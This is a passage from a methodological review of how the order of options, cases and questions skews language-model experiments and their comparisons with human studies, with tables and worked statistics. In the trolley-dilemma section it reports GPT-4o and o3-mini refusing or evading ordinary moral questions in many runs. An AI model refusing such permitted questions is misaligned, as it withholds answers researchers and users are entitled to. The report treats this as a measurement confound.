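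|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

Letter corrections and the reversal product reduce the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only the reversal product makes answers change much less often. Without a remedy, 15.4% of model pairs swapped ranks when the options were rotated. The reversal product lowered this to 10.6%, while PriDe and batch calibration left it unchanged. Applying a letter correction and then the reversal product lowers both factors but requires twice as many orderings.

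The reversal product reduces the skew only partly, because reversing the list pairs A with D and B with C. If a model adds 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log scores of the options at A, B, C and D, the preference cancels, since an option at A gets 3 in one order and −3 in the other, and an option at B gets 1 and −1. A preference for A alone, such as 3, −1, −1 and −1, does not cancel, because an option at A or D gets a total of 2 and an option at B or C gets −2. In the models tested, about half of the letter preference remained after the reversal on average.

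Part of the fall in the flip rate came from questions where the model settled on a wrong answer. With the reversal product, the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every ordering rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Of the questions whose answers stopped changing, 39% ended up with a constant wrong answer. In nine out of ten of these cases, combining the orderings fixed the answer on the wrong option that the model had already chosen most often across the individual orderings.

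Yuan and Yuan argue that when a model acts as a judge, averaging over orderings averages its preferences but does not correct them. A majority vote over a fixed set of orderings returns one answer per question, so its flip rate is zero by construction, even for a model that guesses. On a moral dilemma, where there is no answer key to expose the problem, a stable verdict after averaging may hide a nearly even split. The researcher should report the flip rate before averaging and the votes behind each verdict.

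All these flip rates assume that the model gives the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. Commercial models often don't, so Ok and colleagues put 535 questions from MMLU to three of them, with the options in four rotations, and repeated one of the rotations. The table shows how often two calls gave different answers:

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
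| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering clearly changed answers more often than repetition only for gpt-6-luna. Its flip rate was 34% over the four rotations and half that when identical prompts were repeated, so the 34% overstates its sensitivity to order. If a model gives different answers to identical prompts, its flip rate across orderings can be interpreted only alongside its flip rate when the same ordering is repeated, with the same number of calls in both comparisons.

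## Comparing order effects in models and in people

Many experiments on models copy a human study along with its counterbalancing, which is often two orderings, each given to half of the participants. Two orderings may be enough for people whose answers hardly depend on order, but a model's answers to the same material can depend on it far more. Even when people and models both react to order, as people clearly do in trolley cases, they may do so for different reasons. Most of the models compared with people in this way are now outdated, but the difficulties of the comparison remain.

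### Share of variance and size of the shift

In 2019 Cao and colleagues told people that a man and a woman had each carved up a pig, and that a "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a butcher. The participants rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this opinion was, each on a seven-point scale. Other participants judged the same kind of opinion about firefighters or construction workers. The man came first for half of the participants and the woman for the other half.

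*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* compares the 604 people with 630 responses each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The first two columns of the table show the share of variance that order explains, after excluding the variance explained by the other terms. The last column is in points on the seven-point scale and is calculated from the published standard deviations and test statistics.

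| | Order | Order × profession | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.116 | 0.285 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.269 | 0.377 | 0.58 |

Order mattered 58 times as much to Claude as to people by the measure in the first column, but only about twice as much by the measure in the last. The gap is so wide because a share of variance compares the shift with the spread of the answers, and Claude's answers hardly varied. In the butcher case, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 1.60 for people. A shift of a third of a point is about a fifth of the standard deviation for people, but more than twice the standard deviation for Claude.

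The human shift was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 0.26 points either way. The average shift in people could therefore be as large as Claude's, but it is unlikely to be as large as GPT-4o's.

The interaction with profession is better evidence of a difference between Claude and people. Claude's rating in the firefighter case must have changed by about 1.1 points with the order, and its other two ratings by much less. A shift of that size in one profession would have been noticeable in a sample of 200 people. Claude's firefighter average of 2.4 is the midpoint between roughly 1.8 in one order and 2.9 in the other, so how much more leniently it judged the opinion about firefighters than the one about construction workers (1.5 on average) depends heavily on the order.

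Other experiments in the same paper don't support a general rule that models react to order and people don't. When Person X talked about doctors, one experiment found no detectable order effect in people or in either model, and another found a small one in GPT-4o only. This is weak evidence about Claude, because in the first experiment it gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales in 99.5% of its responses, which left no room for an effect to appear.

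In another experiment, order affected both the people and the models. The 294 people, and each model in 420 runs, considered a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated the chance again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before or after making those two estimates. The effect of order on the final estimates of the chance that the man was the doctor was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the estimates from the two orders didn't overlap.

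Part of Claude's effect looks like good reasoning. It always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies that the surgeon must be the doctor. When Claude gave this estimate first, it was 100% certain of that conclusion in all 210 runs, but when it gave the estimate second, its median answer was 95%. The effect in GPT-4o is harder to interpret because the model refused to estimate the percentages when asked for them first. The researchers then added a line asking for its best guess, but only in that order, so the two orders also differed in wording.

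When the researchers replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, the order of the questions again affected the models' answers, but it did not affect the answers of the 348 people. Evidently, a human order effect can appear in one task and not in a very similar one, so a single human result is an unreliable standard for judging a model.

### A match that neither order produces

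In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated a survey experiment on affordable housing with eight open models. In the original experiment, 843 people rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a project an eighth of a mile from their home and for one two miles away. Half rated the near project first. Each model answered in about 720 sessions, in which the prompt assigned it a political party and a status as renter or homeowner.

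The main measure was how much more support fell among owners than among renters when the project moved closer. It was −0.285 in people and −0.242 in Qwen 2.5 14B, the only model to meet the criterion for a match that the researchers had set in advance. But the order of the two projects changed Qwen's result by 0.367. Because each order made up half of the sessions, we can work out the result for each:

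| | Near project first | Far project first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (approximate) | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.285 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.242 |

Qwen hardly distinguished owners from renters in one order, and in the other it showed a difference one and a half times as large as the human one. It matched the human difference only when the two orders were averaged. Counterbalancing worked as intended, since neither project gained from its position, but the average doesn't describe how Qwen answered in either order.

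Moving the project closer changed Qwen 2.5 7B's support by only 0.03 points on average, because opposite effects in the two orders nearly cancelled out. The effect differed by 0.897 points between the orders, which means that support rose by about 0.48 points in one and fell by about 0.42 in the other. In people, support fell by 0.465 points.

Order also changed the owner–renter measure significantly in three other models, by 0.367 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.163 in Mistral 7B and 0.100 in Gemma 3 12B. The human shift was 0.036, which was not distinguishable from zero. Cai and colleagues tested each shift against zero but did not test the difference between a model's shift and the human one, so they do not conclude that these four models are more sensitive to order than people.

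The caution is justified because the 95% interval for the human shift runs from −0.169 to 0.235, so people could be as sensitive as Gemma or Mistral without the survey having detected it. The evidence that Qwen 2.5 14B differs from people is stronger. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 0.33 between its shift and the human one, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.57. This estimate is probably too high, since Qwen's shift was one of the two largest of eight.

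More runs would not show whether the other models' order effects differ from the human one. The human shift alone has a standard error of about 0.10, so even with unlimited runs, a difference of less than 0.2 would not reach significance. Comparing order sensitivity requires a human sample large enough to measure the human order effect precisely, and most human studies recruited only enough people to measure something else.

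### Criminal evidence and personality questionnaires

Models and people can both show an order effect but respond differently to a related change in procedure. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of evidence within a case, using six simplified criminal cases from an experiment that Wojciechowski and colleagues ran in Poland with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. Each case stated the charges and then gave one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, in either order. The participants in Poland rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, and gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. Some also had to give a rating after the first part.

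GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) judged English translations of the same cases. For each prompt, each model completed 720 separate trials, 30 for each combination of case, order and rating procedure. GPT-4o showed a robust order effect, and GPT-5.2 showed a similar but weaker one. Asking for an early rating also changed GPT-4o's final rating, but not in the way it had changed people's. This difference is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o judges cases as people do, though a researcher who looked only at the order of the evidence could have concluded that GPT-4o does.

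Bessis and colleagues also tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification. These prompts had only small, inconsistent effects. The order effect was weaker in the newer model, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

The absence of an order effect is also weak evidence that a model resembles people. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models a 120-item personality questionnaire in a single conversation, with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or cycling through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo produced stable profiles, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. *CAPE* described the two GPT models as more human-like because Schell and Oswald (2013) had reported that item order made little difference to people's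 results.

But a program that always picked the first option would be just as stable. A further test shows how closely the four models followed their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues falsified the conversation so that every earlier answer appeared to be the middle option. The models normally chose that option for two or three of the 120 items. With the falsified history, the GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini and Llama switched to it completely. Gemini and Llama, the two models whose profiles depended on the order, thus followed their earlier answers most closely. Researchers cannot run this test on people, because they cannot rewrite a person's earlier answers.

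### The QQ equality

The Clinton and Gore poll suggests a more demanding test of resemblance. The share of people who trusted only one of the two men was almost the same in both orders, although the order moved the individual shares by up to eight points. Two psychologists, Wang and Busemeyer, had derived this near-equality from a theory of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, and it is therefore called the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. For two yes/no questions *A* and *B*, let

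$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}),$$

where the subscript gives the order of the questions. The equality states that $q = 0$. In the poll, $q$ is −0.004.

Probability theory doesn't require this equality, since different people answer in each order, and the prediction has no adjustable parameter to fit to the data. Its success in 72 human datasets is therefore impressive, and makes the equality an obvious thing to check in a model. If the model's answers satisfy it too, perhaps they come from a process similar to the one in people.

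Kang proves that this inference fails, because a very simple mechanism also satisfies the equality. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability *r*, whatever the second question is, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first. The two answers can differ only if the respondent does not repeat, so

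$$P(\text{answers differ}) = (1-r)\,[\,p_A(1-p_B) + (1-p_A)\,p_B\,].$$

Swapping *A* and *B* leaves this unchanged, so $q$ is exactly zero. The order still affects the totals, because the share who say yes to the second question moves towards the share who say yes to the first.

With the poll's first-position shares of 50% and 68%, and a 40% chance of repetition, the mechanism gives:

| | Repetition | Actual poll |
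|---|---|---|
| Clinton, asked second | 57.2% | 57% |
| Gore, asked second | 60.8% | 60% |
| Trusted only one, Clinton first | 30.0% | 22.1% |
| Trusted only one, Gore first | 30.0% | 22.5% |

Blind repetition satisfies the equality and nearly reproduces the order effect on both politicians. It fails only on how many people trusted just one of them, which the equality does not test. Repetition also predicts that order effects will be proportional to the gap between the two questions' first-position shares, but Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 in other human data. Researchers can therefore rule out simple repetition in people, but only with evidence beyond the equality.

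A slight change to the mechanism breaks the equality. Suppose respondents repeat 60% of their noes but only 20% of their yeses. With the same shares, the answers differ for 26.4% of respondents in one order and 33.6% in the other. A model that fails the test might just be more likely to repeat a no than a yes.

### An audit with almost no variation

In July 2026 Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 18 pairs of questions asked in successive turns. For each pair, he read the model's probabilities for the possible first answers, inserted each of those answers into the conversation separately, and read the probabilities for the second answer. This gave the full distribution of answer pairs without sampling. A pair passed if $q$ was within two percentage points of zero. Five pairs passed and thirteen failed.

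This seems to show that the model differs from people, but the result is almost uninterpretable because the model's answers are nearly deterministic. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the measurements gave one answer a probability above 99%. If a model is always certain and exactly one of its two answers changes with the order, the answers agree in one order and differ in the other, so $q$ is 1 or −1. If neither or both change, $q$ is 0. For such a model, the test shows only whether exactly one answer changed, whereas in human surveys it detects a fine balance between thousands of opinions.

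One of the pairs that passed shows how little a pass can mean:

| | Yes to both | No to both | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* first | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0% |
| *B* first | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Changing the order shifted the share of yes answers by 39 percentage points on both questions. The equality still holds because the answers to the two questions never differed from each other in either order.

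The answer labels also mattered. Swapping A and B switched four of 13 pairs between pass and fail. For another pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other. Their average, 0.18, counts as a failure but is far from both values.

Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent hardly made its answers more varied, but it changed individual results drastically. The result for one pair went from −0.01 to −1.00. The experiment passed all the technical checks Kang had specified beforehand, so faulty measurement probably doesn't explain the changes.

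Kang draws no conclusion about models in general from one small model. He recommends checking whether the answers vary enough before interpreting any test of this kind. Giving each run a different persona might create variation more like that of a population. But some personas could have a positive $q$ and others a negative one, and these would cancel, so that the total passes. A study should therefore also report the results for each persona.

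### A pilot before copying a human design

A researcher can run a pilot to find out whether a human study's orderings are enough for a model. As with flip rates, the pilot has to compare the variation between orderings with the variation between repeats of the same ordering. Sandhan and colleagues measured both for option order. At temperature 0, they gave each model the questionnaire three times with the same prompt and three times with the answer options in different orders. The table shows the percentage of items on which all three answers agreed.

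| Model | Separate questions, same prompt | Separate questions, reordered | One conversation, same prompt | One conversation, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 36.7% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.3% | 100% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.2% | 45.0% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

These models are outdated, but the same comparison works for newer ones. Gemini and Llama would have looked perfectly reliable in a pilot that only repeated the same prompt. If a pilot had only reordered the options, every change in GPT-4-Turbo's answers would have looked like an order effect, although in the conversation nearly as many items changed without reordering.

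For case order, a pilot could go as follows:

1. Draw 20 random orderings of the cases and run each one three times, in every condition of the planned study.
2. For each case, calculate the variance among the three runs of an ordering, and average it over the 20 orderings.
3. Average the three answers for each ordering, and calculate the variance of the 20 averages.
4. Subtract a third of the first variance from the second. The remainder estimates the variance due to order.

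Suppose the variance among runs is 0.10 and the variance of the averages is 0.30. Chance alone would give the averages a variance of about 0.03, which leaves 0.27 for order, or 73% of the total (0.27 + 0.10). A design that gives hundreds of runs to two or three orderings would then be far less precise than it looks, by the variance formula for shared orderings, and the researcher should use many more orderings. If the variance of the averages is instead close to 0.03, the design used with people is probably good enough.

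Two cases can be ordered in only two ways, and the human design already covers both. The researcher should then use the pilot to compare the study's main result between the two orders, as in the housing experiment. If the results differ as much as Qwen's did, the researcher should plan to report both and collect enough runs to estimate each. The same comparison is worth making for every condition.

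A model may be sensitive to order even if it gives the same answer in every run of a pilot. Claude's ratings of the opinion about doctors, for example, were already at the bottom of the scale, so no order could have lowered them. Using a finer scale or less extreme cases, or measuring the probabilities of the answer tokens, may reveal an effect.

To compare a model with people, researchers should present the cases to both in the same orders and estimate the difference between their order effects in scale points, with a confidence interval. Two effects of similar size are not enough to show that the model resembles people. Researchers should also specify beforehand which case they expect to influence which, in what direction, and what should happen when the procedure changes, then check whether the model follows the human pattern on all of these.

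## Findings that changed or held when the order was varied

A published result can depend on order without anyone noticing. The surest test is to rerun the study with only the order changed. Readers who can't do that can still learn a lot from the published counts by working out what a program would seem to prefer if it always picked the same option without reading the cases.

### Self-driving cars with failed brakes

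In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave language models the same task in 2024. In each scenario, the model had to name the better of two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto concluded that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Unlike people, all the models except Llama 2 7B seemed to prefer saving less fit people over fit ones.

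Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 7B and 50,000 scenarios and got practically the same results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 chose B in almost every valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. A model that always picks the second option should show no preferences if the design is balanced, so Oh and Demberg suspected that the scenarios were unbalanced and counted what appeared under each label.

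The table, calculated from their counts, shows the preferences a program would appear to have if it always answered "Case 1". The last column uses the scenarios that Oh and Demberg generated after correcting the code.

| Apparent preference | Original scenarios | Balanced scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group over smaller | 75% | 49% |
| Humans over pets | 25% | 50% |
| Young over old | 24% | 50% |
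| Higher over lower status | 75% | 50% |
| Fit over less fit | 74% | 49% |
| Women over men | 25% | 49% |

In two further comparisons, between passengers and pedestrians and between swerving and driving on, one alternative always appeared as Case 1 and the other always as Case 2. No analysis of those answers can separate a preference for an alternative from a preference for its label.

For the other comparisons, we can estimate how much damage the imbalance did. Suppose a model answers "Case 1" with probability *s* whatever the scenario contains, and "Case 1" spares the fit group in a share *c* of the scenarios. The model then appears to spare the fit more often than the less fit by

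$$(2s-1)(2c-1).$$

If a model always answers "Case 1", the spurious preference is about 50 percentage points. GPT-4 chose Case 1 in 36% of its valid answers in the balanced scenarios. With the same bias, the original scenarios would have produced a spurious preference of 14 points for the less fit, which is the direction Takemoto reported. The formula gives only about 1 point for GPT-3.5, which chose the two labels almost equally often, and 3 points for Llama 2 with the original labels. The imbalance may therefore explain much less in some models than in others. Its effect could be larger than these averages if a model chooses by label mainly in close calls, and a choice between fit and less fit people may well be one.

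In the balanced scenarios, two versions of the small OLMo model showed almost no preference in many comparisons, and one of them answered "Case 2" 99% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed fairly consistent preferences, but many of these differed substantially from those in Takemoto's study, and there was no longer a clear preference about fitness.

Balancing the scenarios removes the confounding but doesn't stop a model from reacting to order. Oh and Demberg therefore changed the prompts for four open models and counted how often the answer changed. In one version they swapped the labels and left the scenarios in place, so that "Case 2" came first. In another they swapped the scenarios under the usual labels. The last column shows how often the answer changed when they put a row of hash signs between the instructions and the scenarios, which is a useful comparison because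 the order stayed the same.

| Model | Labels swapped | Scenarios swapped | Hash signs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 11% |

Mistral's result looks more like a preference for a position than the preference for a label to which Oh and Demberg attribute it. A model that preferred the label "Case 1" would have switched scenarios when the labels were swapped, but Mistral rarely did.

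For Llama 3.1 70B, 19% of the answers changed when the scenarios were swapped, but 11% changed when only the hash signs were added. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. The effect of order is probably closer to 8 percentage points, the difference between the two figures, than to 19.

In a control test where one outcome killed people and the other killed nobody, the same model chose correctly in 99.7% of scenarios in either order. Oh and Demberg conclude that the large models understand the task but cannot reason about moral dilemmas. However, we would also expect instability from a model that rates the options in many dilemmas as nearly equal, so the instability isn't good evidence of an inability to reason. Some of Takemoto's conclusions also held. Across the changed prompts, Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving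 more lives and about saving humans over pets, the two preferences that Takemoto had found in most models. All of these models are now outdated, and Oh and Demberg didn't test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on the changed prompts.

### Reasoning models and utilitarian answers

A retest can overturn a finding even when order had little effect. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. A utilitarian answer here is one in favor of sacrificing one person to save five. They named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer "Yes or No", always in that order.

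In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. He also tried three changes to the prompt: he reversed the answer options to "No or Yes", described the dilemma in full, or asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it. Each percentage of yes answers in the table comes from 100 runs. Switch is the lever dilemma and Push is the footbridge dilemma.

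| Dilemma | Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch | o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch | o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Push | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push | GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Push | o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
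| Push | o3 (reasoning) | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

The claim about reasoning does not hold for Switch. GPT-4o looked less utilitarian only because it refused or evaded the original question in 69% of runs. When given a full description or asked about permissibility, it agreed with the reasoning models. The original study's fixed answer order was fair to criticise, but it did not produce the result, since GPT-4o said yes in 14% of runs with either order.

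Order did affect other answers. GPT-4o-mini's yes answers to Switch fell by 12 percentage points, too large a drop to attribute to chance with 100 runs per version. In Push, reversing the order mainly changed how often the reasoning models refused. For o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and no answers rose from 12% to 46%, while yes answers stayed at 2%. Discarding the refusals would make utilitarian (yes) answers appear to fall from 14% to 4%.

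The original claim partly holds for Push. When the dilemma was described, the reasoning models answered "Yes" in 43% and 71% of runs, and the other two models never did. But GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" in 92% of runs when the question was about permissibility. It also answered "Yes" to Switch in a version that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its "Yes" answers are poor evidence of any moral view.

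Himmelreich changed one feature of the prompt at a time, which isolates the effect of order. But this meant he tested the reversed answers only with the original wording, where refusals were common. It is unknown whether order would change o3-mini's 71%.

The date of the runs changed the answers as much as the order did. GPT-4o answered yes to the original Switch prompt in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% on 14 March, although the model version was the same. If Himmelreich had run the old order on the first date and the reversed order on the second, he would have mistaken this 16-point difference for an order effect. Researchers should mix runs with different orders and send them on the same day.

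### A synthetic survey panel in Korea

Changing the order can shift individual results a great deal without altering a study's conclusion. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had models answer questions about media use as thousands of fictional Koreans, and compared the answers with a national survey. Each persona answered 36 items in one prompt, always in the same order. Kim and Cho concluded that such panels cannot replace surveys.

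To test whether the order caused the result, the researchers ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on 1,141 of the personas in four rounds on the same day, three in the fixed order and one with a new random order for each persona. The table shows the percentage of people who use each service, with the first fixed-order round as the baseline.

| Service | Survey | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
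| Video streaming | 89.2 | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| YouTube | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Short videos | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Messenger | 92.5 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Metaverse | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Mean error (points) | – | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Random order reduced the mean error by 2 points, but only because the error for short videos fell from 36.4 to 9.7 points. Without that item, the mean error would have risen from 14.0 to 15.5, because the overestimates for generative AI and subscriptions grew. A researcher who reported only the overall error would have wrongly concluded that random order made the panel generally more accurate.

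When the fixed order was repeated, no service's result differed by more than 2.8 points between any two rounds, so noise doesn't explain larger shifts. Under random order, five shifts were statistically significant, and four exceeded 2.8 points: short videos, subscriptions, generative AI and social networks. The direction of the error stayed the same for every service, and the panel was still far too inaccurate to replace a survey. This is good evidence that the fixed order didn't cause the negative conclusion, at least for Gemini. Kim and Cho didn't repeat the test with EXAONE, the other model in the study.

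The experiment also can't show which earlier items lowered the figure for short videos. The item came right after those on streaming and YouTube, and it called short videos an "OTT service", a term that Koreans associate with subscription streaming. In a separate test in the fixed order, replacing that term with the names of short-video services raised the figure from 31.6% to 76.8%. That test counted all personas, while the table counts short videos only among users of streaming services, so the two effects can't be compared directly. Nobody tested the new wording in random order, which would have shown whether the effects of wording and order overlap.

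### A flipped scale for demographic personas

Some studies balance the order properly and report only the combined result. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3-mini, answer 193 World Values Survey questions like members of ten demographic groups. One described the group in the prompt. The other used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on posts from online forums for each group. The trained versions came closer to the distribution of human answers on individual questions. The prompted personas reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better, though both methods did badly on this measure.

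The researchers drew 500 answers per question and flipped the response scale for half of them. They then converted the flipped answers back to the original scale and rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1. Without an order effect, the averages for the two halves would be about equal. For the prompted personas, the average was between 0.44 and about 0.50 with the original scale and between 0.25 and 0.27 with the flipped one. The model leaned towards options near the end of the list.

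This shift of about 0.20 is far larger than the differences between the groups' averages on the same scale, which were at most about 0.06. Flipping the scale could even change which group scored higher. In OpinionGPT, the version for women averaged 0.08 more than the version for liberals with the original scale and 0.06 less with the flipped one. These averages combine many unrelated questions, so they are weak evidence of what women or liberals think. But they show that the order effect differs between groups, and researchers using one fixed scale could have mistaken part of it for a difference in values.

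Pooling the two halves balances the order but makes the answers look more diverse. If the halves' averages are 0.20 apart, the gap adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of the combined answers. The prompted personas had an average variance of about 0.075, so flipping the order may account for an eighth of it or more. This matters because Williams and colleagues also compared the diversity of the models' answers with that of people's, and found that OpinionGPT's answers were often more diverse.

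The researchers report their main conclusions only for both orders together, so it remains unclear whether those conclusions depend on order. They could check this with their existing data by calculating the distance from the human answers and the correlations separately for each order, and seeing whether OpinionGPT and the prompted personas still rank the same way.

### The text and the purpose of a rule

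Nunes and colleagues found that models' judgments of whether someone has broken a rule, like people's, depend on both the rule's text and its purpose, and this result held when the response scale was reversed. In the first experiment, the models rated their agreement that the rule was broken from "1 - Strongly disagree" to "7 - Strongly agree". A model that simply tended to answer 6 or 7 whenever a case involved a dog in a restaurant with a no-dogs rule would have produced the same result.

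The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with four newer models: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In half of the runs they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Strongly agree" and 7 meant "Strongly disagree". A model that kept giving the same numbers regardless of their meaning would then have appeared to excuse the violations it had condemned before. The researchers also used four system prompts and tested both the published stories and newly written ones.

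The effects of violating the text and violating the purpose kept their direction under every variation. The estimates ranged from 1.75 to 2.72 for text and from 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose. Both effects were significant every time the researchers analysed each model separately for each scale, system prompt and set of stories. The models' average ratings also remained close to people's, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.78.

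With up to 30,000 ratings per model, statistical significance is weaker evidence than the range of the estimates. The size of both effects changed significantly with the scale. So the finding that text and purpose matter is robust, but a claim about exactly how much they matter has to specify the scale.

Reversing this scale changed both the order of the verbal labels and the meaning of the numbers. This rules out a simple preference for a label's position or for a particular number, but if the ratings had changed, the researchers couldn't have told which change was responsible. The test also doesn't measure the effect of case order. Only 61% of the possible ratings from Gemini 3 Flash were usable, so it would be worth checking whether one version of the scale lost more runs than the other.

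In the experiment on time pressure (the one with the swapped groups), the models answered yes or no by number. Nunes and colleagues swapped the numbers but left "Yes" first, so they tested the effect of labels rather than order. The effects of text and purpose again held in every analysis. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller effect, the influence of time pressure on the weight of the text, was significant in only four of six analyses. Each analysis covered one system prompt or one numbering and had only a quarter or half of the data, so some of the nonsignificant results may reflect small samples rather than a real change. Either way, the evidence for the time-pressure effect is much weaker than the evidence for the effects of text and purpose.

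### Two waves of worker evaluations

Order can also affect people who judge model output. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate answers that 41 language models gave to realistic work tasks. Five models answered each task. The researchers counted an answer as successful if a manager would accept it without edits, and estimated how success changes with the time a person needs for the task.

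Overall, 60% of the answers succeeded, and the success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The researchers measure this decline with a slope, the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. They contrast their estimate with the slope of −1.08 that Kwa and colleagues found mainly for software and research tasks. A flat slope suggests that AI is improving on short and long tasks alike, instead of suddenly mastering tasks of a certain length.

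An early wave of the survey reportedly used a fixed display order, and a later wave used a random one. The table shows the slopes and what they imply for a task ten times as long as one with a 60% success rate.

| Data | Slope | Success on the longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Early wave, fixed order | −0.361 | 51% |
| Later wave, random order | −0.243 | 54% |
| Both waves | −0.269 | 53% |
| Kwa and colleagues | −1.08 | 34% |

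The main conclusion holds in either wave, because both slopes are far from −1.08. The difference between the waves is harder to explain, because every evaluation in the fixed order came from the early wave. Anything else that changed between the waves, such as the evaluators, the tasks or the models, could have produced the same gap. Order could affect the slope only if it influenced the ratings of short and long tasks differently, since an equal change in the log-odds of success for all tasks would leave the slope the same.

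Statistical adjustment helps with some of these alternatives. When Mertens and colleagues controlled for the evaluators' demographics, the occupations or differences between models, the pooled slope was between −0.17 and −0.25. These controls account for differences in who rated what, but not for an effect of the display order. Controlling for the wave would not help identify the cause either, because it would absorb the order effect together with everything else that changed.

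The later wave could partly answer this question. Because its order was random, the researchers can estimate how position affects ratings of short and long tasks, and then calculate how a fixed order would have changed the slope. This assumes that the early evaluators reacted to position in the same way. A small new sample, randomly split between the old fixed order and a random one, would answer the question without that assumption.

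### Checks for readers

- Find out which kind of order the study varied. A finding that survives reversed answer options may still depend on the order of the cases.
- Count how often each kind of content appears in each position and under each label. Then work out the result for a program that always picks the same one.
- See whether anything else changed along with the order, such as the wording, the date, the model version or the participants.
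- Look for repeated runs in the same order. Without them, chance variation can pass for an order effect.
- Ask for the result in each order, and for the individual items as well as the average.
- Compare refusals and excluded runs between the orders, especially if the percentages leave them out.
- Compare the order effect with the effect that the study claims, in the same units. A shift of 0.20 hardly matters to a difference of 2 points but can easily reverse one of 0.06.
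- Check that the claim matches the estimand. A claim about a case on its own, for example, should not rest on an average over many orders.
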